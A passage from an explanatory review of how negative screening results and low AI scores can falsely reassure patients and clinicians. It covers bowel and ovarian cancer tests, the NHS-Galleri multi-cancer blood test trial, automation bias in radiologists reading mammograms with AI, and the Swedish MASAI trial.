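Screening differs from these cases because most participants have no symptoms, and the result arrives by post. The bowel screening kit also misses many cancers. In the Scottish and English pilot programmes, 30% to 50% of the bowel cancers in screened people were interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due.

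*The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* (Barnett, Weller and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 26 people with interval cancers, held within six months of their diagnosis. The patients had trusted their negative result, and many had taken it as an "all clear". Yet most did not think about it when their symptoms began, because they did not suspect cancer. They put bleeding down to piles, pain down to a bad hip, and tiredness down to age. Most believed they had gone to their doctor promptly, within days or weeks.

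A smaller group did consider cancer and then remembered the result, which led some of them to take their symptoms less seriously. One woman reasoned that anything serious would have shown up in the screening, so her bleeding had to come from a small tear. One man remembered that the programme had told him to see his doctor about such symptoms, but said he had treated the clear result as "another excuse not to go". Another man went to his doctor quickly because he remembered the same advice. Even in this group, the result was rarely the only reason for delay. People also put off the appointment because of a family holiday or a sick spouse.

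These interviews could understate the effect of the result, because a recent all-clear may make people slower to think of cancer even if they don't consciously recall the test. The interviews could also overstate it, because people who waited too long have a reason to blame the screening programme. A comparison with people who had similar symptoms but no recent screen would help, but the study had no such group.

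The focus group participants had no cancer diagnosis. Many thought a negative result might lead to a short delay in seeing a doctor, though they tended to expect this of other people more than of themselves. They said they would see a doctor if a symptom persisted. Some were surprised to learn that a negative result did not rule out cancer, and several who had taken part in screening for years no longer read the letters. Because the participants viewed screening positively and were only imagining symptoms, they could well respond worse to real symptoms than they predicted.

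#### Ovarian cancer after a normal blood test

Medical records don't depend on what patients remember or intend to do. General practitioners in England use the blood marker CA125 as a first test for women with possible symptoms of ovarian cancer, and count a level below 35 units per millilitre as normal. *CA125 test result, test-to-diagnosis interval, and stage in ovarian cancer at diagnosis* (Funston, Mounce and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 456 women diagnosed with ovarian cancer within a year of the test. The test had been normal in 105 of them, or 23%.

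| | Normal CA125 | Raised CA125 |
|---|---|---|
| Women with ovarian cancer | 105 | 351 |
| Median time from test to diagnosis | 64 days | 35 days |
| Share with a slow-growing "borderline" tumour | 49% | 13% |
| Share found at stage I or II, where the stage is known | 86% | 35% |

Women with normal CA125 results waited almost twice as long, and a quarter of them waited more than four months. Doctors still found most of their cancers at an early stage, but this does not mean that the wait was harmless. CA125 tends to stay normal when a tumour is small or slow-growing, so these women mostly had less dangerous disease to begin with. Even excluding borderline tumours, the odds of an early-stage diagnosis were nine times higher after a normal result. To find out whether the delay did harm, researchers would need to compare women with normal results and similar tumours who waited for different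 lengths of time. Funston and colleagues say that their study cannot show how many women got worse while they waited.

Patients' choices explain only part of the wait. NICE's guideline recommended an ultrasound scan for a woman with a raised CA125 level but did not say what should happen after a normal one, which left the next step to the doctor and the patient. Only 11 of the 105 women had a second CA125 test before their diagnosis. The level had risen in eight of them but had reached 35 in only three. As with CoDE-ACS, one label covers very different risks, since a woman with a level of 34 is much more likely to have ovarian cancer than a woman with a level of 1.

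### Habits

Researchers have mostly asked whether learning of a high risk persuades people to live more healthily. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands et al., 2016) pooled trials in which people learned their genetic risk of a disease, and found no clear effect on smoking, diet or exercise. If personal risk estimates rarely lead people to adopt healthy habits, they may also rarely lead people to give them up.

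The trials do not prove that a reassuring result leaves behaviour unchanged. A trial that gives everyone a personal estimate usually reports an average over people with high and low results. If high-risk people smoked a little less and low-risk people a little more, the average might not change. Genetic risk is also fixed for life, whereas a low score from a model that uses blood pressure and cholesterol might seem more like a reward for good behaviour or permission to relax.

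There is a little evidence on how patients respond to good news. According to Renzi and colleagues, two small American studies found that women examined their own breasts less often after a biopsy showed that a lump they had found was benign. In one of the studies, women whose doctor or screening programme had found the lump were more likely to increase their self-examinations. The women who found their own lumps may have concluded that their checks were unreliable. A low risk score could therefore change patients' habits in either direction, depending on what they conclude about their own judgement.

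False alarms can affect whether people attend later screening. British research found that women who had a suspicious mammogram but turned out not to have cancer were less likely to come to their next screening, and that some were distressed for up to three years. Reviews from other countries reached different conclusions. The British women had been through a frightening episode, so they are a poor guide to how people behave after receiving only good news. Whether such people skip later screening matters a great deal for newer tests that check for many cancers at once.

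### The NHS-Galleri trial

Galleri is a blood test that screens for more than 50 types of cancer. Tumours shed fragments of DNA into the blood, with chemical marks that differ from those on DNA from healthy cells. The laboratory reads these marks and uses a machine-learning classifier to assess whether the pattern suggests cancer and, if so, which part of the body it probably comes from. A negative result means that the test detected no cancer signal.

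The largest test of Galleri's value was NHS-Galleri, a randomised trial in England sponsored and paid for by GRAIL, the American company behind Galleri. The organisers invited about 1.5 million people aged 50 to 77, and 142,250 gave blood and entered the trial. The laboratory tested the samples from half of them and stored the rest. The organisers invited participants back to give two more annual samples, and almost nine in ten returned to give the third sample.

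Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test in the randomized controlled NHS-Galleri*, report its accuracy over three years. A total of 3,051 cancers came to light within a year of a test, and the test had flagged 937 of them, a sensitivity of 30.7%. Its specificity was 99.55%. These figures are close to those of the invented test B, and so is the effect of a negative result. The likelihood ratio is

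(1 − 0.307) / 0.9955 = 0.70.

For a person with a 1% risk of cancer, a negative result lowers the risk to 0.7%. Similarly, in the trial, about 1.55% of all tests were on people diagnosed with cancer within a year, compared with 1.08% of negative tests, giving a negative predictive value of 98.9%.

The test was much better at finding some cancers than others:

| Cancer | Found by the test | Missed by the test | Share found |
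|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel | 186 | 130 | 59% |
| Lung | 127 | 126 | 50% |
| Breast | 56 | 301 | 16% |
| Prostate | 103 | 713 | 13% |
| Melanoma | 4 | 153 | 3% |
| All cancers | 937 | 2,114 | 31% |

Some of the cancers counted as missed may have developed after the blood sample, since nobody could know who had cancer on the day. Doctors found two-thirds of them at stage I or II, and many were prostate cancers, which often grow slowly. For the 12 cancer types that cause most cancer deaths, the test's sensitivity was higher, at 63% in the first year and about 50% in the next two. Neal and colleagues still advise against using a negative result to rule out any particular cancer, and say the test should complement existing screening programmes. A woman who skipped a mammogram because of a negative Galleri result would be relying on a test that missed five out of six breast cancers.

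#### A missed target and fewer emergencies

The trial's main aim was to reduce diagnoses of stage III and IV cancers among those 12 types, and its designers had projected a fall of about 20%. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*, report no fall, with 706 people in the tested group receiving such a diagnosis compared with 688 in the control group. The tested group had fewer stage IV cancers than the control group (341 compared with 394) but more stage III cancers (360 compared with 287). One explanation is that the test caught some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have reached stage IV. The stage IV result is only suggestive, because the trial's plan ruled out formal testing of further outcomes once the main one had failed.

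Over three rounds of screening, 225 people in the tested group learned that they had cancer through an emergency visit, 21% fewer than the 286 in the control group. (An earlier summary for participants, NHS-Galleri's *Did the test change how people were diagnosed?*, put the difference at 25%.) If thousands of people had ignored their symptoms because of a negative result, the tested group would probably have had more emergency diagnoses. The lower number may suggest that negative results did not cause delays on a large scale, but it does not prove this.

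The trial can't show how people respond to a reassuring result, because it never gave anyone a negative result. Nurses contacted only people who tested positive. Everyone else heard nothing, whether the laboratory had tested their blood or stored it, so any reassurance they took from that would have been about the same in both groups. Emergencies probably fell because positive results led to the investigation of 937 people with cancer, some of whom would otherwise have ended up in an emergency department.

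In the Galleri trial, NHS screening programmes found 236 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the control group. It is more likely that Galleri found some of these cancers first than that people in the tested group skipped their mammograms and bowel kits, since they had received no negative result to reassure them. The trial did not collect individual records of who attended screening.

Critics objected to this design before the results came out, because it hides any change in behaviour after a negative screen. The trial's leaders replied in *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial* (Sasieni, Swanton and Neal, 2025) that no trial of an experimental test could measure this properly. In routine screening, people learn that strong evidence supports the test and that a negative result means their risk is low but not zero. Trial participants learn only that the test may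 or may not work, so they would trust a negative result less.

The reply is a good reason not to treat behaviour in a trial as an exact forecast, but a weaker reason not to measure it. If people delayed seeking care after a negative result from a test of unproven value, they would probably delay at least as much after one from an established test. The secrecy had a scientific purpose. NHS-Galleri tells participants that it will not reveal their group because knowing it "might alter the way they behave about their health", which would have made the effect of finding cancers early harder to isolate. But a health service that adopted the test would presumably tell people their negative results, and any resulting change in behaviour would then be part of the test's effect.

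NHS-Galleri therefore measured the test with almost no false reassurance, so patients who ignored symptoms because they felt reassured can't explain the missed target. In routine use, some patients might ignore symptoms for that reason, and the results could be worse than in the trial.

#### How much delay would matter

The harm from false reassurance depends on how many people put off seeing a doctor after a negative result, and that measurement is missing. For every 10,000 tests in the trial, Galleri found 48 people with cancer and gave a negative result to 107 others who were diagnosed with cancer within a year. If the negative result led one in ten of those 107 people to put off seeing a doctor, the test would delay diagnosis for about 11 people, compared with the 48 it found. If it led nearly half to do so, the two numbers would be about equal.

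The two groups are not equivalent, so a simple count is misleading. Many of the missed cancers grow slowly, so a delay of a few weeks might not matter, and the test does best on some of the most dangerous types. But flagging a cancer does not always help the patient, and some of the 48 would have been diagnosed soon anyway. The bowel cancer interviews suggest that well under half of patients delay, but 26 people who agreed to talk about their cancer are not a reliable basis for an estimate.

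Skipping other screening could do more damage than a delay of a few weeks. PATHFINDER, an earlier study of Galleri's original version, found 36 cancers in 35 people. Over the following year, doctors diagnosed another 86 cancers in people with negative results. Other screening tests found 38 of these, and only nine of the 86 were at stage III or IV. So at least some people kept attending screening after a negative result. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether others stopped.

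The Galleri blood test is on sale in the United States, where buyers receive their negative results. McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* describes a 51-year-old firefighter whose test found no sign of cancer. He was not falsely reassured, because he had also been offered a free MRI scan and had it anyway. The scan showed a very early kidney cancer that the blood test had missed.

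Vohnoutka reports in *FDA Panel Narrowly Backs Multi-Cancer Blood Test Despite Doubts It Works* that FDA advisers narrowly supported Galleri, a multi-cancer blood test, in 2026, while cancer specialists warned of false reassurance. In November, the British government announced another trial of cancer blood tests, with tens of thousands of patients (Department of Health and Social Care, *New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier*, 2026). If the organisers tell a random half of the people with negative results immediately and the rest later, they could compare how soon each group reports a new symptom and how many attend their next screening appointment.

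## What clinicians do when the AI flags nothing

A clinician who gets a low result has to decide how hard to keep looking, and may do so without noticing. Researchers can study this decision more directly than a patient's decision about whether to go back to the doctor, because they can give doctors the same scans with and without AI and count what they miss. In these experiments, doctors miss a cancer much more often when the AI fails to mark it than when they read the scan without AI. But the experiments are small, and their test cases include a far higher proportion of cancers and AI errors than a clinic would see.

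### Omission errors and complacency

The terms "omission error" and "commission error" come from aviation, where psychologists studied the new errors that came with cockpit automation. Skitka defines both in *Automation*, a report for NASA. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not detect it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's advice without checking it, or despite other evidence, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless spot.

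Skitka tested 80 students on a simulated flight task. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and press a button when certain events occurred. Half of them had a computer aid that announced the events, and they knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. Overconfidence in the aid does not explain the difference, because the students who used it estimated that it announced only 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

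The students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events compared with 83.7 for the others, but the aid made them worse at the few events it missed. Experiments with medical AI have shown a similar pattern.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes automation complacency as a failure of attention, in which a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and performance suffers. Automation bias is a failure of judgement, in which a person gives the system's output too much weight against other evidence. Either can lead a radiologist to leave a shadow out of the report when the software hasn't marked it. A complacent radiologist never looks at that part of the image because the software marked nothing there, while one showing automation bias sees the shadow but dismisses it because it was unmarked.

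*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments in many fields, concludes that automation complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for people's attention, as they do in most hospital work. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. The review also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

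### Why a missing flag is hard to question

In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) propose the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert or a low score as positive evidence that the patient is safe, whatever the system's miss rate. A flag points to a place on the image or names a diagnosis, so a doctor has something specific to check. To check that the software missed nothing, a radiologist has to search the whole image, which is the work the software was supposed to make easier. When time is short, a result with no flags gives the radiologist a reason to stop searching, and that reason seems stronger the more reliable the system has been.

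Karraz and Shahin add that the harm is hard to trace. If a doctor follows a false alert, the alert is in the record, but if the software misses a tumour and the radiologist then misses it too, the record shows only the radiologist's mistake.

In one example, a chest X-ray system detects 95% of lung nodules, and the hospital requires radiologists to write down their own opinion before they see anything the software has flagged. This guards against wrong flags. But when a nodule is among the 5% that the software misses, no flag triggers the rule, and the radiologist may only glance at the image.

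Omission trust is a theory, and Karraz and Shahin say that researchers still have to test whether it differs in practice from automation bias. The idea is also less new than it looks, because Skitka's definition of automation bias already included errors that follow from a missing recommendation, while Karraz and Shahin define it as reliance on an active one. The earlier paper *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* noted that automation bias was reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

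In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises trainees to interpret an image themselves before they open the AI output. If a hospital made this a rule for every image, it would apply even when the AI flagged nothing, though radiologists would lose some of the time the software saves. A hospital can also store each "no findings" result, so that there is a record when the AI misses a nodule.

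A radiologist is right to treat a missing flag as evidence. If the chest X-ray system has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, an unmarked image lowers the odds of a nodule by a factor of 18 (0.90/0.05). But the radiologist makes a mistake by using the result twice, as evidence that the patient is well and as a reason to search less. The final report then depends mostly on the software, while the patient believes that a radiologist has checked the image as carefully as before.

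### Rare targets

People who search for something rare miss a larger share of it, even without any software. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, making this point about North American breast screening, where he says about 0.4% of women have cancer. AI could remove the mammograms that look most clearly normal so that radiologists see cancer more often, but Wolfe calculates that removing half of all cases would only raise the share with cancer to 0.8%.

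When software marks suspicious areas but the radiologist still reads every image, the problem gets worse for unmarked images. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 400 have cancer. The software marks 80% of the cancers and images from 10% of the healthy women.

| | Women | With cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the software | 10,280 | 320 | 3.1%, or 1 in 32 |
| Not marked | 89,720 | 80 | 0.09%, or 1 in 1,120 |

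A radiologist could read 1,000 mammograms with no AI flags and not come across a single cancer. Nobody else will catch a mistake on these images. If people miss more cancers simply because cancers are rare, radiologists will do worst on this group even if they don't trust the software at all.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites laboratory work in which accurate computer-aided detection reduced people's tendency to miss rare targets. When the software was inaccurate, people relied on it too much and missed more cancers.

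### Experiments with cancers that the AI missed

Alberdi and colleagues gave mammograms to two groups of readers, one of which used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that predates current AI and marks suspicious areas. When the software failed to detect a cancer, 21% of readings with it were correct, compared with 46% without it. Some of this gap could reflect differences between the two groups.

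In an American experiment, five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with and without AI, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The researchers made up the AI's results and labelled four of the cancers "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these four cancers without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it, depending on the set-up.

The radiologists missed the fewest cancers when the supposed AI drew a box around the suspicious area on the X-rays it called abnormal. The cancers that the AI failed to flag had no box, so the boxes can't have helped directly. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left the radiologists more attention for these. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain the improvement. With four cancers and five radiologists, each condition had only 20 relevant readings.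 The researchers had also picked cancers that radiologists would usually find, which left plenty of room for the AI to make them miss more.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a commercial product and tracked the readers' eyes. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit, a program that scores regions of the breast from 0 to 100 for suspicion and marks those that score 10 or more. The researchers knew from laboratory tests or three years of follow-up which women had cancer. They chose the cases to include many AI errors:

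| | AI flagged | AI did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 26 | 14 |
| No cancer | 14 | 6 |

Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found ten when reading alone (median sensitivity 71%) and five or six with the AI (39%).

The loss is similar in size to the one in the older mammogram experiment:

| Experiment | Found without AI | Found with AI that missed them |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, older software | 46% | 21% |
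| Chest X-rays, invented AI answers | 97% | 67% to 79% |
| Mammograms, Taib and colleagues | 71% | 39% |

#### Searching less or judging differently

On the missed cancers, the readers' eyes paused on the image 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This difference is very small, amounting to less than one pause over 25 seconds, the median reading time for cases without marks given in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Taib and colleagues nevertheless attribute the missed tumours to a reduced search, which would be complacency, in the journal paper quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026).

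Such a small change seems unlikely to explain why the readers found so many fewer cancers. Some readers may have looked at the tumour, as they had six weeks earlier, but decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it, which would be automation bias. The eye-tracking figures can't show whether this happened, because they cover pauses on the whole case, not time spent on the tumour.

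Taib and colleagues also found that readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. This is odd, because readers don't know when the AI is wrong, so if a missing mark makes them look less, it should do so for healthy women too. The test set had only six healthy women whom the AI had correctly cleared, probably too few to show such an effect.

Surprisingly, readers using the AI also recalled fewer of the 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged. Their median specificity for these women rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie describes one woman for whom the AI marked three regions of the breasts, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on her mammogram without AI, but only two did with it.

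The readers may have taken a score of 35 as reassurance, even though it came with a mark. If so, that reassurance was right for the healthy women and wrong for those with cancer. The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second session for reasons unrelated to the AI. The design can't rule this out, because every reader did the session without AI first.

#### Experience

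Experience seems to protect doctors better against a wrong flag than against a missing one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some with false alarms from AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with false alarms as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. In an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, Paola Clauser noted the same contrast in that study's readers, who handled false alarms well but missed cancers when the AI did. An expert can look at a marked spot and recognise it as harmless, but has no spot to check when the AI marks nothing.

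Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 40 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 45.5% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong and 82.3% when it was not. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong.

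AI can also make doctors more certain without leading them to look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave reasons for any changes. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trusting the AI more than their own first judgement. The paper suggests this may be "passive reassurance".

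### When the AI is right

These experiments mostly measure what happens when AI is wrong, which is a minority of cases in practice. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) measured the overall effect. Twelve breast radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without AI. Their score for ranking mammograms with cancer above those without rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. In 900 readings of mammograms with cancer, they detected it 785 times with AI and 735 times without, though this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.06). They were no slower with AI and raised no more false alarms.

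With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast, 9.5% of its area compared with 11.1%, and spent a second longer on the tumour. This is efficient when the software marks the right place, but dangerous when the tumour is somewhere else.

AI can help readers find some cancers and lead them to miss others, so its net effect depends on how often each happens. In the earlier example of 100,000 women, the software misses 80 of the 400 cancers. If readers found 71% of these 80 on their own and 39% with the AI, as in the study by Taib and colleagues, they would find 57 without it and 31 with it, a loss of 26. To make up for that loss, the AI's marks would have to help readers find 26 more of the other 320 cancers, a gain of 8 percentage points. This is plausible, since the readers in the study by Gommers and colleagues missed 18% of cancers without AI. In the test set that Taib and colleagues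 used, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, so the marks would have had to add 17 points.

Some researchers think that radiologists trust good AI too little. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes Wolfe as saying that the AI alone did better than the radiologists with AI in the study by Gommers and colleagues. Wolfe adds that the developers could have set the threshold so that the AI flagged every cancer and still labelled half of the healthy women normal.

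That result comes from only 75 cancers, and zero misses in 75 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4%. At that rate, in a population where 0.4% have cancer, about 1 in 3,100 women labelled normal would have it. A radiologist may reasonably spend less time on mammograms with so low a risk, or no time at all. This complicates the charge of complacency, because the proper amount of checking depends on the residual risk and on what else the radiologist could do with the time.

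In a much larger experiment, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 180 hired radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI's estimates. The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues call this underuse "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias.

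The average combines two opposite effects, because the radiologists improved when the AI's probability was close to zero or one and got worse when it was in the middle. Very low scores therefore tended to help them, which is good evidence against the idea that low scores generally do harm. But low scores could help overall and still do serious harm in the few cases where they are wrong.

These radiologists may have underused the AI partly because it gave them a number for each disease and they had to give their own. Readers are more likely to weigh a number than a missing mark, which is easy to accept without thinking. No experiment here compares the two formats directly.

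Agarwal and colleagues also found that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. A faint tumour is hard for both software and people to detect. Suppose the software and a radiologist each miss 20% of cancers. If their errors were unrelated, 4% of cancers would be missed by both. If the radiologist misses half of the cancers that the software misses, that figure rises to 10%. A doctor who finds nothing on an unmarked image should therefore be less reassured than if the two readings were independent.

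### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Chatbots give doctors a written diagnosis instead of a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

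Physicians in the group with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in each group chose to consult the chatbot.

The trial shows that wrong information misleads doctors, but not that they defer to machines more than to other sources. To show that, researchers would have to give other doctors the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. Sánchez cites an experiment that attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI or a human expert, and the advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

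The trial had no group without AI, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with any benefit from good advice. It also had no group without training, so it shows that a 20-hour course did not fully protect these physicians, but not whether the course helped.

Whether a doctor would have believed the same advice from a colleague matters for choosing a remedy, though it makes no difference to the patient. If any plausible error misleads doctors, the priority is to make the advice more accurate and easier to check. If they defer to machines in particular, warnings and confidence displays might do more. The mammogram experiments also cannot show whether the effect is specific to AI, because no reader saw a colleague's clear report in place of the AI's. A radiologist who knows that a colleague found nothing may also look less carefully.

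The trial tested how doctors respond to wrong recommendations, so it provides little evidence about how they respond to missing ones. A closer parallel to an AI that flags nothing would be a chatbot that gives a sensible list of possible diagnoses but leaves out the dangerous one. The doctor would have to notice the omission even though every diagnosis listed could be reasonable.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

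Two-thirds of the women in Taib and colleagues' test set had cancer, compared with about one in 250 in screening. Readers who see a cancer every few minutes are likely to search harder than they would in routine work. The rare-target effect suggests that, in routine work, readers without AI would find fewer of the cancers that the AI missed than they did in the test. Detection would then have less room to fall when they used the AI, so the drop from 71% to 39% could overstate the harm.

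Other differences suggest that the study could understate the harm. Its AI missed 14 cancers and correctly cleared only six healthy women, so an alert reader had reason to doubt it. In the screening example, a reader would see more than 1,000 correctly cleared women for every missed cancer. People are more likely to become complacent with highly reliable systems, and AHRQ, an American health agency, warns that this may happen to clinicians if AI rarely makes errors. The readers in the study also had little experience with AI. With more experience, they might learn which tumours it tends to miss, or they might stop checking. Clauser warns that radiologists who are used to a good system may not notice if it gets worse after a software update.

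There is little evidence from ordinary practice. Pesapane notes that American clinics widely adopted the older detection software, and that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Pesapane blames this partly on how radiologists read scans alongside it, though the software was also much weaker than current AI.

Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The endoscopists may have got used to waiting for a flag and searched less when they didn't have the software. But the study was not randomised, and the mix of patients may have changed.

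A direct test in routine screening would run the AI on every mammogram and show its output to a randomly chosen half of the readers. Follow-up would reveal which cancers the AI had missed, and researchers could compare how many of these each group of readers had found. With 100,000 women per group, the AI would miss about 80 cancers in each. A fall in the share readers found from 71% to 39% would show up clearly. A 10-point fall would still matter to patients, but detecting it reliably would take almost 900,000 women. The Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography enrolled about 106,000, which helps explain why researchers still rely on small test sets with a high proportion of cancers.

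## Trials and hospital systems in which a low score means less care

In the laboratory experiments, readers missed more cancers when the AI marked nothing, although nobody had told them to search less. Some hospitals and screening programmes now have rules that reduce care after a low score. One radiologist may read a scan instead of two, a patient may get a letter instead of an appointment, or a woman may wait years for her next mammogram. Researchers can test such a rule by comparing patients' outcomes with and without it. The strongest evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden.

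### One radiologist instead of two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only 7.2% scored 10, so more than 90% of the women in the AI group had a single reader.

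The radiologists could see the score in their worklist before they started reading. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to finish their own reading before switching the marks on. Hernström and colleagues showed the scores to create what they call a "beneficial bias". Knowing that cancer is rare among low-scoring examinations should lead radiologists to recall fewer healthy women, and knowing that it is common among high-scoring ones should help them miss fewer cancers. But people tend to miss rare targets, so a cancer with a low score may be harder to catch.

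*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers over about two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
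| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 29% more cancers in it while recalling almost the same number of healthy women.

#### Why the system can mislead readers and still do better

The software gives most cancers a high score, and two readers without AI miss some of those cancers too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* helps to put numbers on this. In Norwegian screening data, the version that MASAI used gave a score of 10 to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45% of the interval cancers. If the same shares applied in Sweden, 100 cancers among women who had standard double reading would divide roughly like this:

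| AI score | Cancers | Found by two readers without AI | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| 1 to 9 | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 26 |

Moving to a single reader puts at risk only the ten low-scoring cancers that two readers would have found. Suppose the single reader, reassured by the score, misses four of them. AI-supported reading would still find as many cancers as double reading if it helped radiologists find four of the 12 high-scoring cancers that double reading misses. Some of those 12 may not have been visible at screening, but finding four is still a modest target.

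The four women with low-scoring cancers would have been better off under the old system, even though the new one found as many cancers or more. Hernström and colleagues did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms, so they can't tell from their results how many such women there were. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team is now running it on them. They will then be able to compare how many low-scoring cancers the radiologists found in each group.

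If using AI led radiologists to miss some cancers, these might have been invasive lobular cancers, which are often faint on a mammogram. Radiologists found fewer of them in the AI group (31 compared with 40), although they found more invasive cancers overall. The difference in lobular cancers could easily be due to chance, and an earlier study did not find that the software tends to give these cancers low scores.

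A more aggressive rule would leave low-scoring mammograms unread. According to *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, skipping scores of 1 to 5 would have removed 54% of the examinations in a sample with extra cancers, and 39% of the false alarms. It would also have missed 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists found at screening. Another 74 women with scores in that range had interval cancers, 24% of all the interval cancers in the sample. Radiologists had already missed those, so skipping the mammograms would not have made the outcome worse, but it would have removed any chance of finding those cancers at screening.

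#### More cancers found, and perhaps fewer missed

The rise in sensitivity overstates the benefit for wrongly reassured women. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the published rates correspond to only 11 fewer women with interval cancers (82, against 93 in the control group). Most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years, and some might never have caused symptoms.

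Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers. Finding a slow-growing cancer early raises sensitivity even if no woman is spared an interval cancer. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78%. About two-thirds of the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

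The extra cancers may still matter, because most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48). The next screening round should show whether finding these tumours earlier leads to fewer advanced cancers.

#### What a non-inferiority result leaves open

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. Its margin was 20%, so to pass, the trial had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher in the AI group.

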